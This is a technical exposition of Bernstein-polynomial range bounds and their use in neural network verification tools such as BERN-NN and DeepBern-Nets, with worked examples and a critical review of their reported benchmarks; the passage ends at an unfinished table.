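The lower bound can be loose even when the polynomial is smallest at a corner. On [l, u], the degree-L Bernstein coefficients of x^L are l^(L−i)uⁱ, so those of x³ on [−1, 3] are −1, 3, −9 and 27. The lower bound is −9, although x³ is increasing and never falls below −1 on this interval. *Tight Bounds on Polynomials and Its Application to Dynamic Optimization Problems*, a 2024 paper, shows other monotone polynomials with loose bounds. In Garloff's example, a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 stays between −1 and 1 on [0, 1] and equals −1 at the endpoint 0, but its Bernstein coefficients range from −9 to about 17.7.

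### Subdivision and degree elevation

De Casteljau's algorithm tightens the bound by splitting the interval. To split it in the middle, write the coefficients in a row, average each pair of neighbours to get the next row, and repeat until one number remains. For x² on [−1, 1] the rows are:

- 1, −1, 1
- 0, 0
- 0

Reading the first entry of each row from top to bottom gives the coefficients on the left half, [−1, 0], which are 1, 0 and 0. Reading the last entry of each row from bottom to top gives those on the right half, [0, 1], which are 0, 0 and 1. Both halves give the exact range, [0, 1]. Splitting at a fraction λ of the way along the interval uses weights 1 − λ and λ instead of plain averages. Titi and Garloff (2018), in *Matrix Methods for the Tensorial Bernstein Form*, apply the same steps to a box along one variable at a time. Albool and Shoukry (2026) point out in *BernBRS* that each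 new coefficient is a weighted average of the old ones, so subdivision never loosens the bound.

The result was exact after one split because the minimum of x² is at the splitting point. On a general interval with l < 0 < u, the coefficients are l², lu and u², so the lower bound lu is below the true minimum of 0 by at most (u − l)²/4. Halving the width therefore cuts the worst possible error to a quarter. Garloff states this quadratic rate for every polynomial on a box, with an error in the lower bound of at most ε/4^s after s rounds of halving all the sides, where ε does not depend on s. Zhang, Hormann and Yap (2026) note that bounds based on Taylor expansions also converge quadratically, whatever the degree of the expansion, but they describe a framework that converges faster.

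Degree elevation keeps the interval and rewrites the same polynomial at a higher degree. To go from L to L + 1, compute

new bᵢ = i/(L + 1) · bᵢ₋₁ + (1 − i/(L + 1)) · bᵢ.

For x², this turns the coefficients 1, −1, 1 into 1, −1/3, −1/3, 1 and then into 1, 0, −1/3, 0, 1. At even degrees the lower bound is −1/(L − 1), so getting within 0.01 of the true minimum requires a degree above 100. Garloff's general limit on the error is γ(L − 1)/L², which falls like 1/L. The constant γ is computed from the polynomial's ordinary coefficients.

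The difference grows with the number of variables. To make the error 100 times smaller in n variables, elevation needs roughly 100ⁿ times as many coefficients, while uniform subdivision needs about 10ⁿ boxes. Garloff's theorem gives subdivision a convergence rate of 1/κ² for κ pieces per side. *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions*, a 2025 paper, gives a rate of only 1/κ, which would make subdivision look no faster than elevation.

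A verifier can prove that p is positive without subdividing uniformly, by discarding every box whose smallest coefficient is positive and splitting the others. If the smallest coefficient on a box is zero or negative and is at a corner, that corner is a counterexample and the verifier can stop. This is branch and bound with Bernstein bounds in place of linear ones. *A Two-Stage Construction of Positive Curvature on the Gromoll-Meyer Sphere* (2026) uses this method in a geometric proof. The proof writes a quadratic in Bernstein form of degree 4 and shows that its five coefficients, which depend on two angles, are always positive. The subdivision ends with only 15 rectangles.

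Checking a property takes more subdivision near the limit where it starts to fail. Garloff looked for the largest range of parameters over which a control system stays stable, and the exact limit was 4. Disproving stability took two levels of subdivision at 8 and 13 levels at 4.001.

### Slow convergence at a kink

The ReLU is not a polynomial, so it has no exact Bernstein coefficients and has to be approximated. Take the interval [−2, 2], which contains the pre-activations of both neurons in the two-neuron example. At x = 0, the weight Bᵢ(0) is C(L, i)/2^L, the probability of i heads in L tosses of a fair coin. The approximation at 0 is therefore the average of max(0, −2 + 4i/L) over the number of heads. Only terms with i > L/2 contribute, and for even L they add up to

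(2/L) · Σ C(L, i)(2i − L)/2^L = C(L, L/2)/2^L.

The sum simplifies because C(L, i)(2i − L) = L·[C(L − 1, i − 1) − C(L − 1, i)], so neighbouring terms cancel. Since the ReLU is 0 at 0, this value is the approximation error at 0. The error is 1/2 at degree 2, no smaller at degree 3, and 3/8 at degree 4. By Stirling's formula, it approaches √(2/(πL)), or about 0.8/√L, as L grows. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues show that the approximation never falls below the ReLU and that its error is largest at the kink.

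The coin tosses also explain the rate. The number of heads typically differs from L/2 by about √L/2, and neighbouring grid points are 4/L apart, so the points in the average are typically about 2/√L from zero. At a kink, the error is proportional to this distance. For a smooth function, the linear changes on the two sides cancel, and the error depends on the distance squared, which is proportional to 1/L. *On a Nash curve selection lemma through finitely many points* (2025) cites the general result that the rate is exactly 1/L at interior points where the second derivative is not zero. For example, the approximation of x² on [−1, 1] is x² + (1 − x²)/L.

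| Degree | Error at 0, ReLU on [−2, 2] | Error at 0, x² on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 16 | 0.196 | 0.063 |
| 64 | 0.099 | 0.016 |

An error of 0.01 requires degree 100 for x² and about 6,400 for the ReLU.

Sampling does not give the best polynomial of a given degree either. At degree 2 it gives (x + 2)²/8, whose maximum error on [−2, 2] is 1/2. The polynomial (x + 1)²/4 also stays on or above the ReLU, since it exceeds x by (x − 1)²/4, and its maximum error is only 1/4. Its squared error integrated over the interval is also smaller, 0.05 instead of 0.2, which contradicts Fatnassi and colleagues' description of the Bernstein polynomial as the tightest upper bound in the least-squares sense.

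### Coefficients in many variables

A polynomial of degree L in each of n variables has (L + 1)ⁿ Bernstein coefficients. At degree 2, that is 9 for two variables, 59,049 for ten and about 3.5 billion for twenty. If the degree Lᵢ differs between variables, the count is the product of all the Lᵢ + 1.

The implicit Bernstein form avoids storing them. The coefficients of a single term, such as x₁³x₂², are products of the coefficients of its one-variable factors, so it is enough to store one short row per variable. Fatnassi and colleagues give the example x₁³x₂² − 30x₁x₂ on [1, 2] × [2, 4], with degree 3 in x₁ and 2 in x₂:

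| Term | Row for x₁ | Row for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁³x₂² | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4, 8, 16 |
| −30x₁x₂ | −30, −40, −50, −60 | 2, 3, 4 |

Each coefficient of the whole polynomial comes from choosing one position in each row, multiplying the chosen entries within each term and adding the results. The third entry for x₁ and the last for x₂ give 4·16 − 50·4 = −136, the smallest of the twelve coefficients. This coefficient is not at a corner, so the bound is not exact. The true minimum is about −126.5.

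Storing a polynomial with t terms takes nt(L + 1) numbers. That saves nothing in this small example, but with ten variables, degree 3 and five terms, it takes 200 numbers instead of about a million. The saving disappears if the number of terms grows exponentially.

Finding the smallest coefficient is harder than storing them all implicitly. Fatnassi and colleagues' general procedure computes every coefficient on a GPU without keeping the array, which saves memory but still takes exponential time. When all the inputs are positive, they evaluate only two coefficients. *PolyARBerNN* (2022) claims an amount of computation that does not depend on n if no variable changes sign on the box. Both shortcuts rely on monotonicity. On such a box, the coefficients of a single term increase or decrease steadily along each variable, so their extremes are at corners, but the coefficients of a sum of terms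 need not be monotone. On the unit square, 2x₁x₂ − x₁ − x₂ has the coefficients 0, −1, −1 and 0. The coefficients at the opposite corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both 0, so evaluating only those two misses the minimum of −1.

No polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest Bernstein coefficient of every polynomial unless P = NP. For a graph with n nodes and one variable xᵢ per node, the sum of 2xᵢxⱼ − xᵢ − xⱼ over the edges has degree 1 in each variable, so its Bernstein coefficients on the unit box are its values at the 2ⁿ corners. At a corner, an edge contributes −1 if its two ends have different values and 0 otherwise. The smallest coefficient is therefore minus the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the nodes are split in two, and finding that number is the NP-hard maximum cut problem.

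Sparse polynomials are often much easier to bound. Titi and Garloff describe three tests that narrow down where the smallest Bernstein coefficient can be when no variable changes sign. In earlier experiments, these tests and the implicit form sped up the computation by up to several orders of magnitude. All the polynomials in those experiments had low degree and few or no terms with more than one variable. The tests are less likely to succeed when each variable appears in many terms. If the box contains the origin in its interior, splitting it so that no variable changes sign also produces 2ⁿ boxes.

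For quadratic polynomials, linear programming can approximate the range with less computation. *Polytope Based Computation Of Polynomial Ranges* treats the squares and pairwise products of the n variables as new variables and encloses their possible values in a polytope with on the order of n² faces. On random polynomials with up to ten variables, the bounds were only slightly looser than those from larger polytopes.

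Another way to reduce the number of coefficients is to work on a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, where a polynomial of total degree 2 in ten variables has only 66. *An alternative proof of a PTAS for fixed-degree polynomial optimization* (2013) cites a limit on the looseness there too. For a polynomial of degree L in any number of variables, the spread of the coefficients is at most C(2L − 1, L)·L^L times the true range, or 12 times at degree 2 and 270 times at degree 3. But input sets in verification are usually boxes, and the standard way to cut an n-dimensional box into simplices produces n! of them, or 3.6 million for ten inputs.

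## Propagating Bernstein polynomials through a ReLU network

BERN-NN (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) bounds every neuron between two polynomials in the network's inputs. The method resembles linear bound propagation, with polynomials in place of linear functions. The Bernstein coefficients of the final pair of polynomials give the output bound. BERN-NN-IBF (Fatnassi and colleagues, 2024), its successor, uses a better lower polynomial and stores the polynomials more compactly.

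### Enclosing one ReLU

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The upper curve is the ReLU's Bernstein approximation of degree L,

B(z) = Σ max(0, zᵢ)Bᵢ(z), with grid points zᵢ = l + (u − l)i/L.

The Bernstein polynomial lies on or above the ReLU because the ReLU is convex. The average of the grid points, weighted by Bᵢ(z), is exactly z, and the same weighted average of a convex function's values at those points is at least its value at z. This argument would fail for tanh, which is convex below zero and concave above it.

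BERN-NN gets the lower curve, B(z) − B(0), by shifting the upper curve B down by its value at zero. This is valid if the gap between B and the ReLU is largest at zero. To the left of zero, the gap is B(z), which increases with z because the sampled values do. To the right, the gap is B(z) − z, which never grows with z because the slope of B is a weighted average of the slopes between neighbouring samples, none of which exceeds 1. The proof by Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues properly covers only the left side, but their result is correct.

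On [−2, 2] at degree 2, the upper curve is (z + 2)²/8, and the lower curve is the same curve shifted down by ½, z²/8 + z/2. The upper curve meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval, so the lower curve is ½ below the ReLU there. This makes it a poor lower bound away from zero.

BERN-NN-IBF replaces it with the quadratic that leaves the smallest area below the ReLU. A convex quadratic lies below each of its chords, so it stays below the ReLU on the whole interval if it does so at l, 0 and u. The search for the best one is then a small linear program. Fatnassi and colleagues solve it by comparing three candidates, and the comparison reduces to a simple rule:

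- If −l ≥ 2u, use the constant 0.
- If u ≥ −2l, use z.
- Otherwise, use z(z − l)/(u − l).

On [−2, 2] the rule gives z(z + 2)/4, which touches the ReLU at −2, 0 and 2. The area between the lower curve and the ReLU falls from 4/3 to 2/3.

### From one layer to the next

BERN-NN starts with the inputs, where the upper and lower polynomials are both xᵢ. In each hidden layer it then does the following.

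1. It combines the previous layer's polynomials into bounds on each pre-activation. The upper bound takes the upper polynomial of every neuron with a positive weight and the lower polynomial of every neuron with a negative weight. The lower bound does the opposite.
2. It takes l from the smallest Bernstein coefficient of the lower polynomial and u from the largest coefficient of the upper one.
3. If l < 0 < u, it builds the two ReLU curves for that interval. If the neuron is always active, the polynomials can pass through unchanged, and if it is always inactive, the output is 0.
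4. It substitutes the upper polynomial into the upper ReLU curve and the lower polynomial into the lower curve.

The substitution is sound because the ReLU is increasing. If U(x) is the upper polynomial for z, then B(U(x)) ≥ max(0, U(x)) ≥ max(0, z). B is valid only on [l, u], but U(x) stays in that interval because it lies above the lower polynomial and below its own largest coefficient.

Step 4 requires multiplying polynomials in Bernstein form. BERN-NN scales each Bernstein coefficient by its binomial coefficient, multiplies the results as if they were the coefficients of ordinary polynomials, and divides by the binomial coefficients of the new degree. For example, x on [−1, 1] has the Bernstein coefficients −1 and 1. Scaling leaves them unchanged because both binomial coefficients are 1 at degree 1. Multiplying x by itself then gives 1, −2, 1, and dividing by 1, 2, 1 gives 1, −1, 1, which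 are the Bernstein coefficients of x².

The polynomials record how neurons depend on the same inputs, so terms can cancel in step 1, but the gaps cannot. The gap of a weighted sum is Σ|wᵢ|gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gap of the i-th term, just as in interval arithmetic. If twenty neurons each have a gap of ½ and feed into the next layer with weights of ±1, the next pre-activation has a gap of 10 before its own ReLU adds more.

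### The two-neuron example

Both pre-activations of the two-neuron network lie in [−2, 2], and the coefficients give these limits exactly. At degree 2 the upper polynomials add up to

(x₁ + x₂ + 2)²/8 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)²/8 = ((x₁ + 2)² + x₂²)/4.

The Bernstein coefficients of (x₁ + 2)² are 1, 3 and 9, and those of x₂² are 1, −1 and 1. The upper polynomial is a quarter of the sum of these squares, so its coefficients range from (1 − 1)/4 = 0 to (9 + 1)/4 = 2.5. Each lower curve is ½ below its upper curve, so the lower polynomial is the upper one minus 1, and its smallest coefficient is −1. The output bound is therefore [−1, 2.5].

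The network adds two ReLU outputs with positive weights, so we can clip the lower bound at 0. That leaves [0, 2.5], compared with [0, 3] for α-CROWN and a true range of [0, 2]. BERN-NN's polynomials can't include the clipping, because max(0, p(x)) is generally not a polynomial.

Degree 4 gives [−0.75, 2.375]. Every even degree L gives [−2e, 2 + e], where e is the approximation error at the kink. The upper bound comes from the corner (1, 1), where the first neuron is at the end of its interval and has no error, while the second is exactly at its kink. Because e shrinks only like 1/√L, the upper bound doesn't drop below 2.1 until degree 64.

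The quadratic (z + √2)²/(4√2) gives a tighter upper bound than the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial, 1 + √2, or about 2.414. It also stays on or above the ReLU, since it exceeds z by (z − √2)²/(4√2). BERN-NN-IBF uses the Bernstein polynomial as its upper curve, so its upper bound remains 2.5.

Its better lower curve doesn't help immediately either. The two lower quadratics add up to (x₁² + x₂²)/2 + x₁, whose smallest Bernstein coefficient is again −1, although its true minimum is −0.5, compared with −0.75 for the old polynomial. Splitting the square at x₂ = 0 reveals this difference, because the smallest coefficient then equals the true minimum for both polynomials.

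### Degree growth and linearisation

Substituting a polynomial of degree d into one of degree L gives degree dL. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the degree by L. For a network with H layers, H − 1 of them hidden, the output polynomial has degree L^(H−1) in each input. With n inputs, the full array has (L^(H−1) + 1)ⁿ coefficients. The table gives its size at L = 2.

| Hidden layers | Degree | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
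|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 243 | 59,049 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 3,125 | 9.8 million |
| 3 | 8 | 81 | 59,049 | 3.5 billion |
| 6 | 64 | 4,225 | 1.2 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers. If every layer raised the degree, a single polynomial at the end of the network would occupy about 4.6 gigabytes in single precision, and BERN-NN needs two per neuron.

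To limit this growth, BERN-NN can replace its polynomials with linear functions after every few hidden layers, which resets the degree to 1. One way is to fit a linear function to a polynomial's Bernstein coefficients, then shift it above all of them for an upper bound or below all of them for a lower bound. Albool and Shoukry prove, in the setting of polynomial activations, that such a shift gives a valid bound for any slope. The Bernstein form represents a linear function exactly, so subtracting its coefficients from the polynomial's gives the coefficients of the difference. The smallest and largest of these are safe offsets for the lower and upper bounds.

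Linearisation can discard everything the higher degree gained. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron's upper polynomial is (x₁ + x₂ + 2)²/8. Fitting a linear function to its nine coefficients by least squares, then shifting it up until no coefficient lies above it, gives (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, the upper line of the triangle. Treating both neurons and both bounds this way gives [−1.5, 3], which is looser than the zonotope's [−1, 3]. A dense array also still stores 2ⁿ numbers for a linear function of n inputs, so linearisation stops storage from growing with depth but not with input dimension.

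### Area compared with linear enclosures

The triangle around a ReLU on [−6, 10] has area 30. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues give 80 for "triangulation", but that is the area between the chord and the single lower line y = 0. With CROWN's lower line αz, the area is 80 − 32α, so 80 is the area for the worst slope, α = 0. CROWN's rule sets α = 1 here, which gives 48.

| Enclosure | Area on [−6, 10] |
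|---|---|
| Chord and y = 0 | 80 |
| Zonotope, or BERN-NN at degree 1 | 60 |
| Chord and y = z | 48 |
| BERN-NN, degree 2 | 37.5 |
| Triangle | 30 |
| BERN-NN, degree 3 | 28.1 |
| BERN-NN-IBF, degree 2 | 26.7 |
| BERN-NN, degree 8 | 16.9 |

At degree 2, BERN-NN's enclosure is tighter than any pair of lines that CROWN could use here, but looser than the triangle. Most of its excess area is below the ReLU, where the shifted lower curve adds 23.5. The upper curve adds only 14 above the ReLU, compared with 30 for the chord. The new lower quadratic reduces the area below the ReLU to 12.7, which brings the total below the triangle's.

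A small area does not guarantee a tight output bound, as CROWN's area rule showed. Unlike lines, the Bernstein enclosure's curves also raise the polynomial degree at every layer, a disadvantage that the area doesn't measure.

### Cost on random networks

Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues measured run times on random networks with weights between −5 and 5, using a single GPU. With two hidden layers of 20 neurons and degree-2 curves, run time grew about linearly with the number of inputs up to seven, and faster after that. The number of coefficients per polynomial grows fivefold with each added input, from 25 at two inputs to 390,625 at eight. Run time probably doesn't reflect this growth at first because a GPU processes small arrays in parallel.

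With two inputs, run time was also almost linear in the number of hidden layers, up to five. This trend would not continue with more inputs, because a network with five hidden layers needs 1,089 coefficients per polynomial for two inputs but 39 million for five inputs. Widening layers increased run time more than adding layers did in these tests, since each new neuron needs its own polynomials. On networks with layers of 100 neurons, BERN-NN processed more than 1,000 neurons in under two minutes.

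On random networks with two inputs, over boxes from [−5, 5]² to [−40, 40]², BERN-NN at degree 4 took 25% less time on average than α-CROWN and had a 10% smaller relative volume, the measure of tightness. Raising the degree from 2 to 6 tightened the bounds but increased the running time.

### Six controllers and two measures of tightness

The more practical test uses six neural network controllers with two to four inputs. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues compared BERN-NN with α-CROWN, symbolic interval analysis (SIA, an older tool that propagates linear bounds) and POLAR (a polynomial tool for control loops), averaging the results over five boxes centred at zero, with radii from 1 to 3. They report that BERN-NN, at degree 2 and without linearisation, had the smallest relative volume on every controller except the third, where α-CROWN was tighter. POLAR's volumes were 5 to 23 times as large as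 BERN-NN's, which they attribute to the symmetric error term that POLAR adds at every ReLU.

In the 2022 comparison, relative volume means the average gap between the upper and lower functions over the input box. This is the right measure if a later computation will use those functions, for example in a control loop, but it poorly predicts the width of the output interval. In the two-neuron example, BERN-NN's polynomials are 1 apart everywhere, while α-CROWN's bounds, 0 and x₁ + 2, are 2 apart on average. By this measure BERN-NN is twice as tight, but its output interval before clipping, [−1, 2.5], is wider than α-CROWN's [0, 3].

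Fatnassi and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with a measure based on the width of the output interval. As printed, their formula also divides by the volume of the input box, which scales every tool's result by the same factor on a given box. The table lists both sets of results, and smaller numbers are better.

| Controller (neurons per layer) | SIA, 2022 | α-CROWN, 2022 | BERN-NN, 2022 | SIA, 2024 | α-CROWN, 2024 | BERN-NN, 2024 | BERN-NN-IBF, 2024 |
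|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2, 20, 20, 1) | 2.54 | 3.10 | 1.62 | 2.55 | 3.64 | 1.44 | 1.72 |
| 2 (2, 20, 20, 1) | 6.05 | 5.50 | 5.40 | 9.79 | 8.57 | 9.63 | 9.00 |
| 3 (2, 20, 20, 1) | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| 4 (3, 20, 20, 1) | 9.41 | 17.04 | 6.21 | 8.55 | 15.87 | 8.92 | 7.16 |
| 5 (3, 100, 100, 1) | 53.38 | 77.72 | 35.85 | 53.39 | 77.73 | 54.81 | 42.75 |
| 6 (4, 20, 20, 20, 1) | 2.03 | 2.40 | 1.38 | 2.80 | 3.26 | 3.45 | 2.14 |

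On the new measure, the original BERN-NN beats both SIA and α-CROWN on only one controller, down from five, and is looser than SIA on four. On controllers 3 and 5, the figures for SIA and α-CROWN differ by about 1% or less between the two tests, while BERN-NN's rise by 37% and 53%. The most likely explanation is that the 2022 test already measured the linear tools by interval width, since the average gap between two constants is their difference, but measured BERN-NN by the smaller average gap between its polynomials. If so, most of BERN-NN's apparent advantage came from this difference in measurement.

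BERN-NN-IBF gives narrower bounds than its predecessor on five of the six controllers, by 6% to 38%, and 19% wider bounds on the first. Its bounds are tighter than α-CROWN's on four controllers but are the tightest of any tool's on only three, so Fatnassi and colleagues' own table contradicts their statement that it always gave the most accurate bounds. BERN-NN's largest advantage over a linear tool in either table is a factor of 2.7, which does not support the 2022 abstract's claim that it is orders of magnitude tighter than linear methods.

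The α-CROWN figures may also be unreliable. α-CROWN is looser than SIA on four controllers in both tests, and 86% looser on the fourth controller in the 2024 test. Its slopes are free parameters, so a well-converged run should rarely be so much looser than an older linear method. Poor settings or too few optimisation steps could explain the gap.

BERN-NN took 0.8 to 3.3 seconds on five of the controllers, while α-CROWN took 2.9 to 4.1. On another, whose hidden layers have 100 neurons each, BERN-NN took 41.7 seconds and α-CROWN 3.8. SIA took at most 0.02 seconds on every controller. A verifier could use SIA and spend the time saved on splitting the input box, which is practical with so few inputs and might well produce tighter bounds than a single BERN-NN run.

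Fatnassi and colleagues also report that BERN-NN-IBF ran faster and gave tighter bounds than α-CROWN on the input sets of ten ACAS Xu properties. Their "true" bounds are only inner estimates, computed from 100,000 random inputs. As in the other tests, they ran only α-CROWN's bounding step, without branch and bound, which matters greatly on ACAS Xu. A bound on the outputs over the whole input set is not enough to determine how many properties BERN-NN-IBF could prove.

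### Storing less but checking every coefficient

BERN-NN-IBF stores polynomials in the implicit Bernstein form, so its memory use depends on the number of terms. Adding two polynomials stacks their terms, and multiplying them pairs every term of one with every term of the other. Squaring a polynomial with t terms can produce t² terms before any merging.

On the six controllers, BERN-NN-IBF ran 1.8 to 3 times as fast as BERN-NN. On random networks it was about five times as fast as α-CROWN on average, and its intervals were about half as wide as BERN-NN's in one set of tests. The experiments ran on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, but BERN-NN can use only one, so some of the speed-up in the tests that used all eight comes from the extra hardware. BERN-NN-IBF also scaled better than BERN-NN when each ran on a single GPU.

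In a memory test on random networks with five layers, BERN-NN ran out of its 10 gigabytes at 6 inputs, while BERN-NN-IBF handled up to 25. With 20 gigabytes, the limits were 8 and 47. The BERN-NN limits are puzzling because, at degree 2 or higher, two more inputs make each of its dense arrays at least nine times as large, yet twice the memory was enough. Something other than the arrays must have filled most of the memory at 6 inputs.

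The implicit figures also need an explanation, because three hidden layers of degree-2 curves give a polynomial of total degree 8, which can have nearly 14 million distinct terms in 25 inputs. Storing them all would take about 12.5 gigabytes, so the test probably used linearisation or some other way to keep the number of terms small.

Computation is a bigger obstacle than memory, because every unstable neuron needs the smallest and largest coefficients of its polynomials, and BERN-NN-IBF's GPU routine finds them by computing every coefficient in turn. In principle the routine never has to store the whole array, but the printed algorithm reserves a slot for every coefficient, so the actual code presumably differs.

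A degree-2 polynomial in 25 inputs has about 850 billion coefficients, and a degree-4 polynomial has 3 × 10¹⁷. At ten billion coefficients per second, degree 2 would take about a minute and a half and degree 4 would take nearly a year. The memory test does not include run times.

The two-coefficient shortcut for positive inputs avoids this search, but it can make a network's bounds unsound. For example, the network max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x) computes |2x − 1| for x in [0, 1]. Both pre-activations lie in [−1, 1], and the two lower quadratics add up to (2x − 1)², with coefficients 1, −1 and 1. Checking only the two end coefficients would give a lower bound of 1, but the network outputs 0 at x = ½. Fatnassi and colleagues report that the shortcut had relatively little effect on the bounds in a test with ten inputs, but an exact shortcut would have had none.

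### Rounding

The soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every operation. BERN-NN builds each ReLU curve in Bernstein form, then converts it to ordinary powers of z before the substitution. This conversion can produce large terms that nearly cancel. For the degree-16 curve on [−1, 3], the absolute values of the terms at z = 3 add up to about 1,400, although the curve's value there is only 3. In single precision, each term can be wrong by about one part in 17 million, so rounding the terms can shift the result by about 0.0001.

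At degree 2 the error is usually much smaller, about one part in ten million. But the upper curve equals the ReLU at both ends of the interval, so even a tiny downward error there puts the curve below the ReLU. A later layer with twenty weights of size 5 can also multiply the error by 100, and each further layer can do so again.

Multiplying dense polynomials can also cause overflow, because the binomial scaling factors for different inputs multiply together. At degree 64 with five inputs, the largest product is about 2 × 10⁹¹, which exceeds the range of single precision but not double precision.

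An implementation can restore soundness by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Exact rational arithmetic also works, but it is slow on large polynomials. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues do not mention rounding, so their method as described gives a proof only in exact arithmetic. A rounding error is unlikely to change the verdict if the computed bound is far inside the safety limit, but if the margin is tiny, the verifier has to bound the accumulated error before the result counts as a proof.

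## Networks trained with Bernstein-polynomial activations

BERN-NN has to enclose every ReLU between two polynomials, and each enclosure adds error. *DeepBern-Nets* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) avoids this error by training networks whose activations are polynomials.

### Trainable coefficients on a stored interval

Each neuron in a DeepBern-Net stores an interval [l, u] and a list of Bernstein coefficients c₀, …, c_L. Its activation is σ(z) = Σ cᵢBᵢ(z), where the Bᵢ are the degree-L Bernstein polynomials on that interval. Training adjusts the coefficients together with the weights, so each neuron learns its own activation function. By range enclosure, the neuron's output lies between its smallest and largest coefficients when z is in [l, u].

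The training procedure recomputes each neuron's interval at every step so that the pre-activation z stays inside it. This requires a known box that contains all inputs, such as [0, 1] for each pixel. The procedure propagates the box through the linear layers with interval arithmetic, and each neuron stores the resulting interval for its pre-activation. The smallest and largest coefficients of the neuron's Bernstein polynomial then give the interval after the activation.

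A neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] and pre-activation z = (x₁ + x₂)/2 stores [0, 1] as the range of z. If its Bernstein coefficients are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2, an example used by Khedr and Shoukry, its activation is z³ + z² − z + 1. The coefficients bound the activation within [0.667, 2], while its true range is [0.815, 2].

If a training step raises both weights from 0.5 to 0.55, the stored interval becomes [0, 1.1] and the curve stretches with it. The output at z = 1 drops from 2 to 1.67, although no coefficient has changed. Khedr and Shoukry's algorithm computes the intervals before it updates the weights, so the stored intervals are one update behind when training stops. If the last update were the one above, z could reach 1.1 while the neuron still stored [0, 1], and its output there would be 2.44, above the largest coefficient. An implementation therefore has to propagate the intervals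 once more after the last update.

Polynomial activations often make training unstable because their gradients explode. Khedr and Shoukry argue that the Bernstein form prevents this, since the slope of a degree-L polynomial is at most 2L times its largest absolute coefficient. Their proof omits a factor of 1/(u − l), where [l, u] is the activation's stored input interval. On [0, 0.1], for example, the coefficients −1 and 1 give a line of slope 20, while the stated limit is 2. Gradients can therefore still be large when the interval is narrow.

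### Bounds on a smaller input set

The stored intervals cover the whole input domain, but a robustness proof concerns a small box around one image. Khedr and Shoukry's method, Bern-IBP, propagates this box through the network layer by layer. At each neuron, it applies de Casteljau's algorithm twice to get the coefficients on the smaller interval, then uses the smallest and largest coefficients as bounds on the neuron's output. The work per neuron grows with the square of the polynomial's degree.

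Suppose both inputs of the example neuron lie in [0.6, 0.8]. Then z does too. The first split removes everything above 0.8, and the second removes everything below 0.6.

| Interval | Coefficients | Bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1, 0.667, 0.667, 2 | [0.667, 2] | [0.815, 2] |
| [0, 0.8] | 1, 0.733, 0.68, 1.352 | [0.68, 1.352] | [0.815, 1.352] |
| [0.6, 0.8] | 0.976, 1.061, 1.184, 1.352 | [0.976, 1.352] | [0.976, 1.352] |

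The final bound is exact. Applying interval arithmetic to the formula Σ cᵢBᵢ(z) instead gives [0.632, 1.856], which is more than three times as wide. Interval arithmetic bounds each Bᵢ separately, so it allows the weights to sum to anything from 0.512 to 1.728, although they always sum to 1.

### Lost dependence between neurons

Bern-IBP still passes only intervals from one layer to the next. The two-neuron example illustrates the resulting loss of precision when the ReLU is replaced with its degree-2 Bernstein approximation on [−2, 2], (z + 2)²/8, which has coefficients 0, 0 and 2. The network then computes BERN-NN's upper polynomial, ((x₁ + 2)² + x₂²)/4, whose true range is [0.25, 2.5].

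Bern-IBP computes the exact range of each neuron, [0, 2], and adds the two intervals to get [0, 4], the same bound that interval arithmetic gives for the original ReLU network. Even on a tiny input box around the origin, the computed interval is about twice as wide as the true range, because adding the intervals doesn't cancel the x₂ terms.

### Measured accuracy and tightness

Khedr and Shoukry trained convolutional DeepBern-Nets on adversarial examples and compared Bern-IBP with ordinary interval arithmetic on the same networks. The attack column is again the upper limit on what any verifier could certify.

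| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ε | Verified accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4 | 190,426 | 97.2% | 0.01 | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| | | | 0.03 | 72.1% | 92.5% |
| | | | 0.1 | 65.2% | 75.3% |
| MNIST, degree 2 | 905,882 | 97.1% | 0.01 | 80.2% | 95.4% |
| | | | 0.03 | 56.5% | 90.6% |
| | | | 0.1 | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, degree 6 | 258,626 | 46.8% | 1/255 | 27.7% | 33.5% |
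| | | | 2/255 | 33.5% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 1,235,994 | 54.7% | 1/255 | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| | | | 2/255 | 14.7% | 36.7% |

Interval arithmetic took 3.3 to 5.2 seconds and proved nothing in any of these tests. Bern-IBP took 1.4 to 4.5 seconds but still left 2 to 34 percentage points undecided.

The second MNIST architecture has a higher verified accuracy at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 0.03. This cannot happen with a single network, because enlarging the input box never tightens Bern-IBP's bounds. Khedr and Shoukry probably trained a separate network for each radius, although they list only one clean accuracy per architecture.

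They also report the average lower bound on the classification margin for an MNIST network with about 950,000 parameters. At degree 6 and ε = 0.001, it is 7.05 with Bern-IBP and −2,430 with interval arithmetic. At degree 3 and ε = 0.1, it is −104 with Bern-IBP and −216 million with interval arithmetic. Bern-IBP is much tighter here too, but a negative lower bound does not show that the margin is positive. Part of the looseness is avoidable, because it comes from subtracting separate intervals for the two class scores instead of bounding their difference directly.

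A fairer test compares Bernstein networks with ReLU networks that were also trained to be easy to certify. Khedr and Shoukry took six architectures from an existing benchmark, trained Bernstein versions using Bern-IBP's bounds, and compared their verified accuracy with the benchmark's best result for each ReLU network. They tuned the polynomial degree from 2 to 12 for each architecture. The table gives the best verified accuracy in each group.

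| Dataset and ε | Fully connected, Bernstein | Fully connected, ReLU | Convolutional, Bernstein | Convolutional, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
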